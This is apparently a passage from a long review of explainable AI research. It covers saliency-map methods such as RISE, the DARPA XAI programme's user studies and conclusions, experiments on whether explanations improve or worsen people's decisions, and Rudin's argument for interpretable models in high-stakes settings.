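In one of the paper's examples, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, and the researchers suggested that the training data contained too few black sheep. Suppose the "cow" score averages 0.6 when that sheep is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden. The sheep's pixels then get a value of 0.6. A patch of grass that doesn't affect the score is visible equally often in both cases, so its pixels get 0.4, the average of the two. Because irrelevant pixels don't get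 a value of zero, users should compare pixels only within the same map.

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two scores for testing any saliency map. Deletion removes pixels from the picture, starting with those the map ranks highest, and plots the class probability as they disappear. A good map makes the probability drop quickly, so the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map gives a large area. These are the results for ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50:

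| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Covering one square at a time | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE came first on both scores, even against Grad-CAM, which has access to the inside of the network. But RISE used 8,000 altered pictures for each explanation and LIME only 1,000, so some of its lead over LIME may come from the extra computation. Some RISE maps still contained background noise.

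The deletion and insertion scores can also mislead because a network may react to the damage to the picture rather than to the missing information, a problem that ROAR's retraining was meant to remove. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that if the first region restored is an oval on a plain background, the network may classify it as a balloon. They started insertion from a blurred picture to reduce this problem, but deletion still replaces pixels with a constant colour.

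*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that insertion favours maps that spread importance widely, which it says partly explains RISE's good insertion results. The paper has an interest in preferring deletion, since its own method did best on that score. But its criticism is consistent with an independent comparison in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021). There, RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 0.50, but its deletion score of 0.044 was worse than the 0.014 of both LRP and DeepLIFT. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) had already adapted both scores to networks that locate objects as well as naming them.

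### Using saliency to correct a classifier

Petsiuk and Saenko also worked on a method that uses saliency maps to improve a classifier's accuracy, without showing them to anyone. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, which relies on the fact that when a network confuses similar classes, the right one is often among its top few guesses. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, the network's first guess was right 86.9 per cent of the time, and the right breed was among its first five guesses 98.9 per cent of the time.

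For each training photograph that the network classified correctly, they used a saliency map to find the most important spot and cut out a patch around it. They then blacked out that spot and repeated the process up to two more times. For a bird, the three patches might show the head, the tail and a wing. They trained a second network to name the class from a patch alone.

Given a new photograph, Guided Zoom takes the first network's top three or five guesses and cuts out the patches that support each one. The second network scores how well each patch fits the guess. Suppose the first network slightly prefers one bird species to another, but the patch supporting that guess looks little like the patches for that species in the training data. The combined score can then favour the other species.

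Using three guesses, the method raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.4 on dogs and from 87.5 to 89.1 on aircraft. The gain on birds amounts to about 160 more correct answers on the roughly 6,000 test photographs. Using five guesses, the method also raised the accuracy of a stronger bird classifier from 86.5 to 87.7 per cent.

Matt Turek, who led the programme for DARPA, cited Guided Zoom in a set of slides from July 2021, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, as evidence that explainable AI can improve performance. The slides give slightly lower figures for dogs and aircraft than the paper. The improvement is real, but the comparison was between one network and two, so some of the gain may come from the second network, or from enlarging details of the photograph, rather than from the saliency maps.

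Turek also wrote that Guided Zoom confirms that the classifier uses the correct parts of the image, but it only checks whether the evidence resembles the evidence behind earlier correct answers. In the experiment with huskies and wolves, the classifier had used snow to label its training photographs of wolves correctly, so Guided Zoom would count a patch of snow as good evidence for "wolf".

### Teaching people to predict a network

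The Rutgers team treated explanation as teaching. Its method, Bayesian teaching, searches the training data for a few examples that would lead a learner to the same conclusion as the model:

P(D | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | D) × P(D)

Θ is the model's decision and D is a small set of examples. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that a simulated learner reaches that decision after seeing only D, and P(D) represents any preference for certain kinds of set, such as small ones. For example, if a network labels a photograph of a barn "flagpole", the method looks for two photographs of barns and two of flagpoles that would lead the simulated learner to make the same mistake. When the examples are pixels instead of whole photographs, the calculation is equivalent to RISE.

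*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested this on people. Participants saw a photograph and two labels and guessed which label ResNet-50 had chosen. One group of 66 also saw helpful examples and saliency maps, and another of 76 saw only the photograph and labels.

| Share of guesses that matched the network | Without explanations | With explanations |
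|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8 per cent | 55.0 per cent |
| Photographs the network classified correctly | 85.3 per cent | 78.9 per cent |
| Photographs it got wrong | 32.5 per cent | 44.0 per cent |

People without explanations mostly assumed that the network would give the same answer they would. The explanations weakened this assumption, so people predicted the network's answers better when it was wrong and worse when it was right.

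Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the network is wrong. Yang and colleagues had chosen the photographs so that it was wrong on two out of three. If people kept the same success rates on right and wrong answers with a network that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would predict its answer correctly in about 80 per cent of cases without explanations and 75 per cent with them. At these success rates, explanations increase the share of correct predictions only if the network is wrong more than about 36 per cent of the time. They could still be useful where missing an error does much more harm than a false alarm.

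The team then tried the method on seven trainee radiologists and one medical student (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Explainable AI for medical imaging*). The study used a network that detects pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) in chest X-rays.

Each participant diagnosed an X-ray, then saw four example X-rays, two the network had classified correctly and two it had got wrong. After also seeing a saliency map of the original X-ray, the participant predicted the network's diagnosis of it. On average, participants predicted the network's diagnosis correctly for six of eight X-rays.

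Turek's slides report that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answers better than they could diagnose the disease. This comparison is much less impressive than it sounds, because the radiologists made their own diagnoses before they saw the saliency map, which showed them most of what they needed to work out the network's answer. The network estimates the probability of pneumothorax at each pixel and checks whether enough pixels have a high probability, and the map was a picture of those probabilities. Nobody made predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped.

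In the second part of the study, participants saw the network's diagnosis and decided whether to certify it for similar X-rays. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. Half of the X-rays came with examples and a saliency map, and the rest with only a saliency map. Adding the examples made no reliable difference, although the purpose of Bayesian teaching is to choose good examples. With only eight participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

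The mistaken certifications also show how explanations can fail to protect a user. In 16 of the 25 cases, participants cited their agreement with the network as a reason. They had apparently misread the X-ray in the same way, so nothing prompted them to look for an error.

### A game-playing agent that shows its expected rewards

The Oregon State team studied an agent that had learned to play a simple strategy game through reinforcement learning. The agent controls a tank and each turn must attack one of four objects, choosing the attack with the highest expected future score. That single number doesn't show why one attack is better than another, so the team trained the agent to predict separate scores for six kinds of event, such as damaging an enemy fort or a friendly one, and add these to get the total.

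Suppose attack A has an expected score of +120 from enemy forts and −50 from friendly ones, and attack B has +90 and −5. The totals are 70 and 85, so the agent chooses B. A bar chart of the parts shows that the agent chose B because A posed a greater risk to friendly forts. The bars are faithful by construction because the agent uses these same numbers to choose.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested the bars on 124 people at the university, none of whom were computer science students or had taken an AI course. One group saw the bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At 14 points in the game, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw its actual choice with their group's explanation, if any. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

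Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. Anderson and colleagues also found a significant difference between everyone who had seen the bars and everyone who hadn't. The same comparison for saliency maps was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

The two kinds of explanation drew attention to different things. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for harming friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy, a fault left over from its training. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to destruction, ten had seen saliency maps.

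Describing the agent better did not clearly help participants predict its moves. The share who predicted the next move correctly varied markedly between situations, and the researchers found no evidence that any group improved during the game. Someone testing the agent before deployment might still value the bars for exposing the fault, even if they don't make the agent's next move easier to predict.

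### The programme's conclusions

According to Turek, about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and a researcher guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. This was a lot of testing for a field in which most new methods had no user study. But the total combines many experiments with different tasks and explanations, so no single conclusion is based on all 12,700 people.

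Turek listed his conclusions on a single slide, without effect sizes. The slide cites only a May 2019 report on the first phase's evaluations, so readers can't tell which later experiments support which conclusion. They can partly check the conclusions against the published studies.

His first conclusion was that users prefer systems that explain their decisions over systems that don't. That preference matters to a company that wants people to use its product, but it is weak evidence that they understand the product.

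The second was that explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for people to need help. This is plausible, because someone who already performs well has little room to improve. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that their examples helped people predict the network's correct answers mainly when the categories were unfamiliar, such as two similar breeds of terrier. The slide gives no way to tell in advance whether a task is hard enough.

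Turek also concluded that explanations help more when the AI is wrong and are particularly valuable in unusual cases. The Rutgers experiment with ImageNet photographs supports the first part well, with a rise from 32.5 to 44.0 per cent when the network was wrong. It also found a fall when the network was right, which the slide leaves out.

Another conclusion was that the effort of reading explanations can make users perform worse. In the Oregon State study, the people who saw the most material gave the best descriptions, but they had at least eight minutes for each decision. That effort would matter more to an analyst in a hurry. According to the slide, measurements can also change over time, though no direction is given, so a result from one short session may not hold for someone who uses a system every day.

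The last conclusion was about advice from users. The Berkeley team built a self-driving system that changes its behaviour to follow users' written rules. Turek reports that this made the car safer and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The extra trust is easier to justify because the car also became safer. If the system had not changed, more trust could mean that users were overlooking more of its errors.

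Advice of this kind partly answers Gunning's question "How do I correct an error?", which DARPA had treated as extra credit. A Carnegie Mellon tool for finding poisoned classifiers also helps answer it. An attacker poisons a classifier by making it give wrong answers whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in an image. The tool produces altered images that suggest possible triggers, which a person then tests. According to Turek, a person with the tool did better than the automated systems available in September 2020. The work also showed that other people could exploit a poisoned classifier without knowing the attacker's exact trigger.

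### How the results compare with the plan

DARPA most wanted to know whether explanations help people do their jobs. The three user studies from Rutgers and Oregon State measured how well people understood or predicted a system, and the X-ray study also measured when they would certify it. None measured whether radiologists made better diagnoses with the network's help or whether players made better decisions. People may well need to understand a system before they can use it properly, but improving their understanding doesn't guarantee that they will perform better.

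DARPA's idea of the user broadened during the programme. In 2016 it focused on analysts and operators who depend on a system's output. By 2021, Turek's slides also listed developers, who use explanations to find faults, and regulators, who check that decisions comply with policy. Methods such as RISE may be most useful to developers, who have the time and skill to test what a map suggests.

The chart of performance against explainability changed less. Turek's version adds the programme's own techniques to those in the 2016 version, but after four years of research it is still labelled "notional" and is not based on measurements.

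DARPA had also hoped for a computer program that could predict how well an explanation would work. Clancey's list of his contributions to the psychology team's work, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, contains only papers, reports and talks. Several give advice on how to run experiments on people and AI systems, including one from 2023 on the minimum rigour such experiments need. The list covers only one member's work, but it suggests the team's lasting contribution was to how researchers test explanations.

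Most of these overall judgements come from people who ran the programme. The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) names Turek as project lead, and David Aha, who co-wrote the evaluation report on his slide with two others, led the evaluation team at the Naval Research Laboratory. Gunning and Turek also co-wrote the programme's 2021 retrospective with two others. They knew the work better than outsiders did but had reasons to present it favourably, as the slide on radiologists shows.

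After the programme ended, the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) kept material from it publicly available. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for another DARPA-led research programme to advance the interpretability and control of AI systems and their resistance to attack.

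## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

DARPA's published studies mostly measured understanding, but other researchers have measured decisions, sometimes with more than a thousand participants. In many of these experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's advice without making them better at spotting bad advice. The clearest gains came when people could use the explanation to check the answer themselves.

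### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He picked out four findings that he believed most AI researchers did not know.

People explain by contrast. Someone who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, give the example of Mr Jones, who opened the window because he was hot. That doesn't explain why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. Similarly, an applicant refused by a bank might be asking why it didn't approve him, or why it approved his neighbour and not him. His debts may answer the first question, but not the second if his neighbour has the same debts. A computer can't easily identify which contrast a person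 has in mind, but once that is clear, its task is easier because it only has to explain the difference between the two cases.

People also expect an explanation to give only one or two of the many contributing causes, and they tend to choose abnormal events over normal ones. Miller's third finding is that statistics alone make unsatisfying explanations. Telling the applicant that most people with his debts default will not satisfy him unless the bank also says why such debts lead to default. Finally, explanation is social, so a good explainer considers what the listener already knows, but a standard SHAP chart shows the same bars to the loan officer and the applicant.

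These findings describe which explanations people accept, and those preferences are sometimes biased. Miller and his colleagues cite experiments in which people disproportionately preferred simple explanations to more likely ones. This evidence supports Lipton's warning against tuning explanations until users like them.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg also accused AI researchers of designing explanations for themselves. They adapted the charge from a book by Alan Cooper, who argued that software is often badly designed because programmers make it for people like themselves. As evidence, they reviewed the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers on the subject, only one based its method on a model from the social sciences. Four used data from studies of human behaviour in their evaluation, ten did not, and the question didn't apply to the other three. They called this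 a light scan and did not demand a user study from every paper, since simpler tests can be enough for early-stage methods.

### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

Later counts of papers that report testing explanations on people range from under 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give the lowest figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers in Scopus with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract, and kept those that also had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". They read the remaining 253 papers and found that 128 reported testing explanations on people, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

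Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,000 papers, so their figure counts them all as untested. Their search terms also leave out "user study", a very common name for such a test. Their search would miss an experiment with 1,626 people, described below, whose abstract contains "user studies" but none of the listed phrases.

A review of healthcare research suggests that Suh and colleagues' search missed many user studies. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) screened the titles and abstracts of about 8,200 papers from all fields and found 1,346 that might contain a user study. Of the 274 healthcare papers they then examined in full, only 82 met all their criteria. If the same share of the 1,346 qualified, there would be about 400 user studies, three times as many as Suh and colleagues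 found. This estimate is rough because other fields may differ from healthcare.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* reports the highest share of papers with a user study, but it covers only leading conferences. Of the 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, 22 per cent included a user study. The share stayed near 20 per cent from year to year, while automated tests became slightly more common. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing pictures.

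The counts are compatible because they cover different sets of papers. About a fifth of the new methods at leading conferences in those years came with a user study, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found 11 per cent for a later, broader set of conference papers. The whole literature includes thousands of papers that only apply an existing method, so the share with a user study is probably a few per cent. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, the true share would be only 7 per cent.

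Many of these tests were also weak. In the conference review, only 23 per cent of the user studies, or about 5 per cent of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report the number of participants. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, and others compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

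### When the formula is in plain view

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a model that is interpretable by design. Some saw its formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used two features for some groups and eight for others, but every group received the same predictions for nearly all the apartments. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

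In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its advice no more closely than people who had an eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

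The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a note pointed out which apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. A bank might help its loan officers more by flagging unusual applications than by showing them all the model's weights.

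The first experiment also casts doubt on testing explanations by asking people to predict the model's output. People predicted the two-feature formula's output well, but the formula did not improve their decisions.

### Accepting good and bad advice alike

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in nearly all the earlier experiments that seemed to show explanations improve decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. Because people with help were still less accurate than the AI alone, anything that persuaded them to follow it more often would have raised their score.

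Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. For the reviews, LIME highlighted words as explanations. One of the researchers, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, had helped invent LIME.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its estimated probability of being right reached 89 per cent. Improving on what either achieves alone is the usual reason for keeping a person involved. Those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer reached 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, and even explanations written by a person did not significantly improve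 accuracy.

The average combines two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Suppose a bank's network is right about 84 of 100 applications. If explanations raise the loan officer's accuracy on those 84 by three percentage points, she makes about 2.5 more correct decisions. If they lower her accuracy on the other 16 by 16 points, she makes about 2.6 fewer. Her total barely changes, but more of her mistakes now come from following bad advice, which researchers call overreliance.

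The book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer there raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could answer those questions correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less.

The team also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, because doubting the AI helped only if they then found the right answer themselves. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants still called the AI's help useful when it came with an explanation of this kind written by a person, against 57 per cent when they saw only the AI's confidence.

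### Do experts do better?

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople recruited online. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, however, Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted faults in a dataset about income and watched 11 data scientists look for them. Six used InterpretML's additive models and five used SHAP, with a tutorial for each tool.

For one planted fault, the researchers changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as careless software might do to fill in missing values. The charts then showed a spike at 38, but only four of the 11 identified the problem. Only one noticed that three categories of employer, such as "Federal Worker" and "Federal Employee", meant the same thing. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but that takes common sense more than a chart.

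Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many leaned towards deploying a model despite signs that something was wrong. They did so even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense, though this was less common among experienced participants. Some trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available.

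In a trial published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians nine written cases of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions. The explanations highlighted parts of the patient's chest X-ray.

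Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a study in which a normal AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over their own baseline without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. Deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

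The explanations had revealed the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But for explanations to protect patients from faulty models, as some regulators hope they will, clinicians must recognise that the highlighted area has nothing to do with the diagnosis, conclude that the prediction is unreliable and then make the diagnosis without it.

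### Experiments in which explanations helped

In other experiments, explanations helped experts perform better. *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments. In the first, workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. In the second, radiologists made 5,650 judgements about whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. Everyone had help from an AI system, and half also saw heat maps of the areas its predictions were based on. The heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 among the radiologists.

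This is stronger evidence than a comparison with people who have no AI, because both groups received the AI's advice. The participants were also doing their normal kind of work. For the radiologists, the benefit is probably between about 1 and 8 points, so it could be small but is unlikely to be zero.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a preregistered experiment with 101 physicians in four groups. One group worked alone, and the others received a language model's diagnosis by itself, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Physicians who saw the reasoning were about 7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. The list of possible diagnoses brought no such gain, so the form of an explanation matters. Most groups had about 24 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

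Some positive results are narrower than the papers' titles suggest. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a test, any explanation that makes people more willing to agree will raise their accuracy, and the test cannot measure how much harm the explanation would do when the advice is wrong.

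*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when a SmoothGrad map was added. Almost all of the gain came from the prediction, and the extra gain from the map was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people saw counterfactual images, LIME or LRP. The counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, which fits Miller's point about contrast, but the participants were not doctors.

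### Pooling the experiments

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments, so one surprising study matters less. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people with explainable AI did better than people working alone, but it found no effect from adding explanations to the AI's predictions. The improvement seems to have come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

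*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference.

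Some explanations may help people even though the average effect is close to zero. Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis combines studies of heat maps for radiologists with studies of highlighted words for online workers, so null results in some settings can hide a benefit in another. It also compares results across experiments that differed in many ways besides the explanations. Still, the meta-analyses show that a company can't assume untested explanations will help.

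### Why the results differ

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is most useful when it helps a person verify the answer, and this accounts for much of the pattern. If a heat map marks a scratch on a circuit board, the factory worker can look at that spot to see whether the scratch is there. Highlighting the word "refreshing" in a beer review shows what influenced the model, but the reader still has to weigh it against the rest of the review. At the bank, a statement that the network counted eight late payments lets the loan officer check the applicant's record, whereas a score of −0.6 for late payments gives her nothing to check.

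*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* examined this more directly by recording where people looked on chest X-rays. The AI's advice was right for 18 images and wrong for six. But each image always came with the same advice, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of a difficult image.

Checking also takes effort, and people may reasonably skip it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. In a small maze, finding the exit is about as easy as checking an explanation, so the explanation saves little effort. In a large one, following a path the AI has drawn is much quicker than solving the maze. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance when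 they made checking easier relative to doing the task alone. People also relied on the AI more carefully when a correct answer paid more. These results agree with DARPA's conclusion that explanations help only on hard tasks, but add the condition that the explanation must be easier to check than the task is to do.

The measured benefit of explanations also depends on the comparison group. Explanations appear to help most when the comparison is with people who have no AI, and less when it is with people who see the AI's predictions. Bansal and colleagues used a still stricter comparison, showing everyone the AI's confidence. A loan officer who sees a confidence of 55 per cent already has reason to be careful, and can read the number faster than an explanation. But the number has to be accurate, and the network that Bansal and colleagues used gave unreliable confidence scores until they corrected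 them. A biased model can also give a wrong prediction with high confidence, and then the user needs some other sign that something is wrong.

### Who uses explanations at work?

Experiments usually give explanations to the person making the decision. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations, where most explanations in use went instead to the engineers who built the models, mainly for debugging, and seldom to the people whom the models affected. Engineers, unlike rejected applicants, can test a suspicion by changing the model. Kaur and colleagues' results suggest that engineers need to do this testing, because they often misread explanation charts.

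The more recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Of its 34 respondents, 44.1 per cent had found it difficult to explain the results to end users, and 38.2 per cent had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Only 11.8 per cent had tested their explanations in a user study.

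## Should high-stakes models be interpretable by design?

Users may not need a separate explanation if they can read the model itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that anyone making serious decisions about people should use an interpretable model unless only a black box performs well enough. Her case is stronger for tabular data with meaningful features, such as data from loan applications, than for images and text.

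### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first premise is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched a bank's black box perfectly, the bank could replace the black box with the explanation. A surrogate that agrees with the bank's network on 90 per cent of applications is wrong about the network's output on the other 10 per cent, and an applicant can't tell which group he is in.

Even a surrogate that makes the same predictions may use different features. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objected that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can use race to approximate a score that doesn't use it. The COMPAS formula is secret,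 so outsiders can't read it to check whether it uses race.

Her second premise is that, for structured data with meaningful features, simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones. She objected that DARPA's chart of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability wasn't based on data. A fair chart would also need to compare similar algorithms, rather than a decision-tree method from 1984 and a deep network from 2018.

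She also thought that tests on a fixed dataset miss a benefit of interpretable models. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' results differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. But reading the models exposed false assumptions and errors in the records, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin concluded that choosing a black box over an interpretable model needs justification. She suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would make organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

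Complexity also causes practical problems. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know to allow for that.

The first premise applies to surrogates that stand in for the whole model. A narrower explanation can be exactly right, such as telling the applicant that one fewer late payment would have got him the loan. Rudin objects that many such explanations leave out too much. In her example, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Yet she accepts that post-hoc explanations can expose faults. One X-ray network was using the word "portable" printed on the images, and she thought that even an explained black box would have revealed this. The dispute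 therefore depends mostly on accuracy, because if a readable model is just as accurate, there is little reason to accept an incomplete explanation of an unreadable one.

### A pattern that was true and dangerous

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could identify the pneumonia patients most likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another system, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

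The data did show this, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent them home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because those records contain the same pattern and a model that has learned it scores better.

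The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the rule too. They knew how to remove it but couldn't tell whether the networks had learned others, such as that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise terms:

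g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the probability of death and g converts it to log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The training procedure fits the curves first, then selects pairs that explain the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

Doctors can read each feature's effect from its curve. Being under 50 contributes about −0.25 to the log-odds of death, and being 85 or older contributes about +0.35. The difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8.

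This model also learned that asthma lowers risk. It learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive treatment was again the reason. Doctors can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Another repair, described in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), is to add a missing feature highly correlated with asthma and retrain the model.

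Someone still has to notice the fault in an interpretable model. Doctors can spot the error in the asthma curve because it contradicts what they know, but a false pattern that seems sensible could easily go unnoticed. When Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists charts from additive models or SHAP, only four identified the artificial spike at age 38.

### Short lists of rules

*Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* gives this list for predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic:

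1. If the passenger was an adult man, the chance of survival was 21 per cent.
2. Otherwise, if the passenger travelled third class, it was 44 per cent.
3. Otherwise, if the passenger travelled first class, it was 96 per cent.
4. Otherwise, it was 88 per cent.

The reader stops at the first line that applies, so the 96 per cent covers only women and children.

To find such lists, Letham and colleagues first collect conditions that are common in the data, then search for lists with a high value of

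P(list | data) ∝ P(data | list) × P(list)

The first factor on the right is higher for lists that fit the outcomes, and the second is higher for lists with few rules and few conditions per rule. The program repeatedly adds, removes or moves a rule at random and tends to keep changes that raise the product.

They applied this to 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, of whom 14 per cent had a stroke within a year. The method produced seven-line lists from more than 4,000 drugs, conditions and other factors. The first line of one list gave a stroke risk of 58.9 per cent for patients over 60 who were paralysed on one side of the body.

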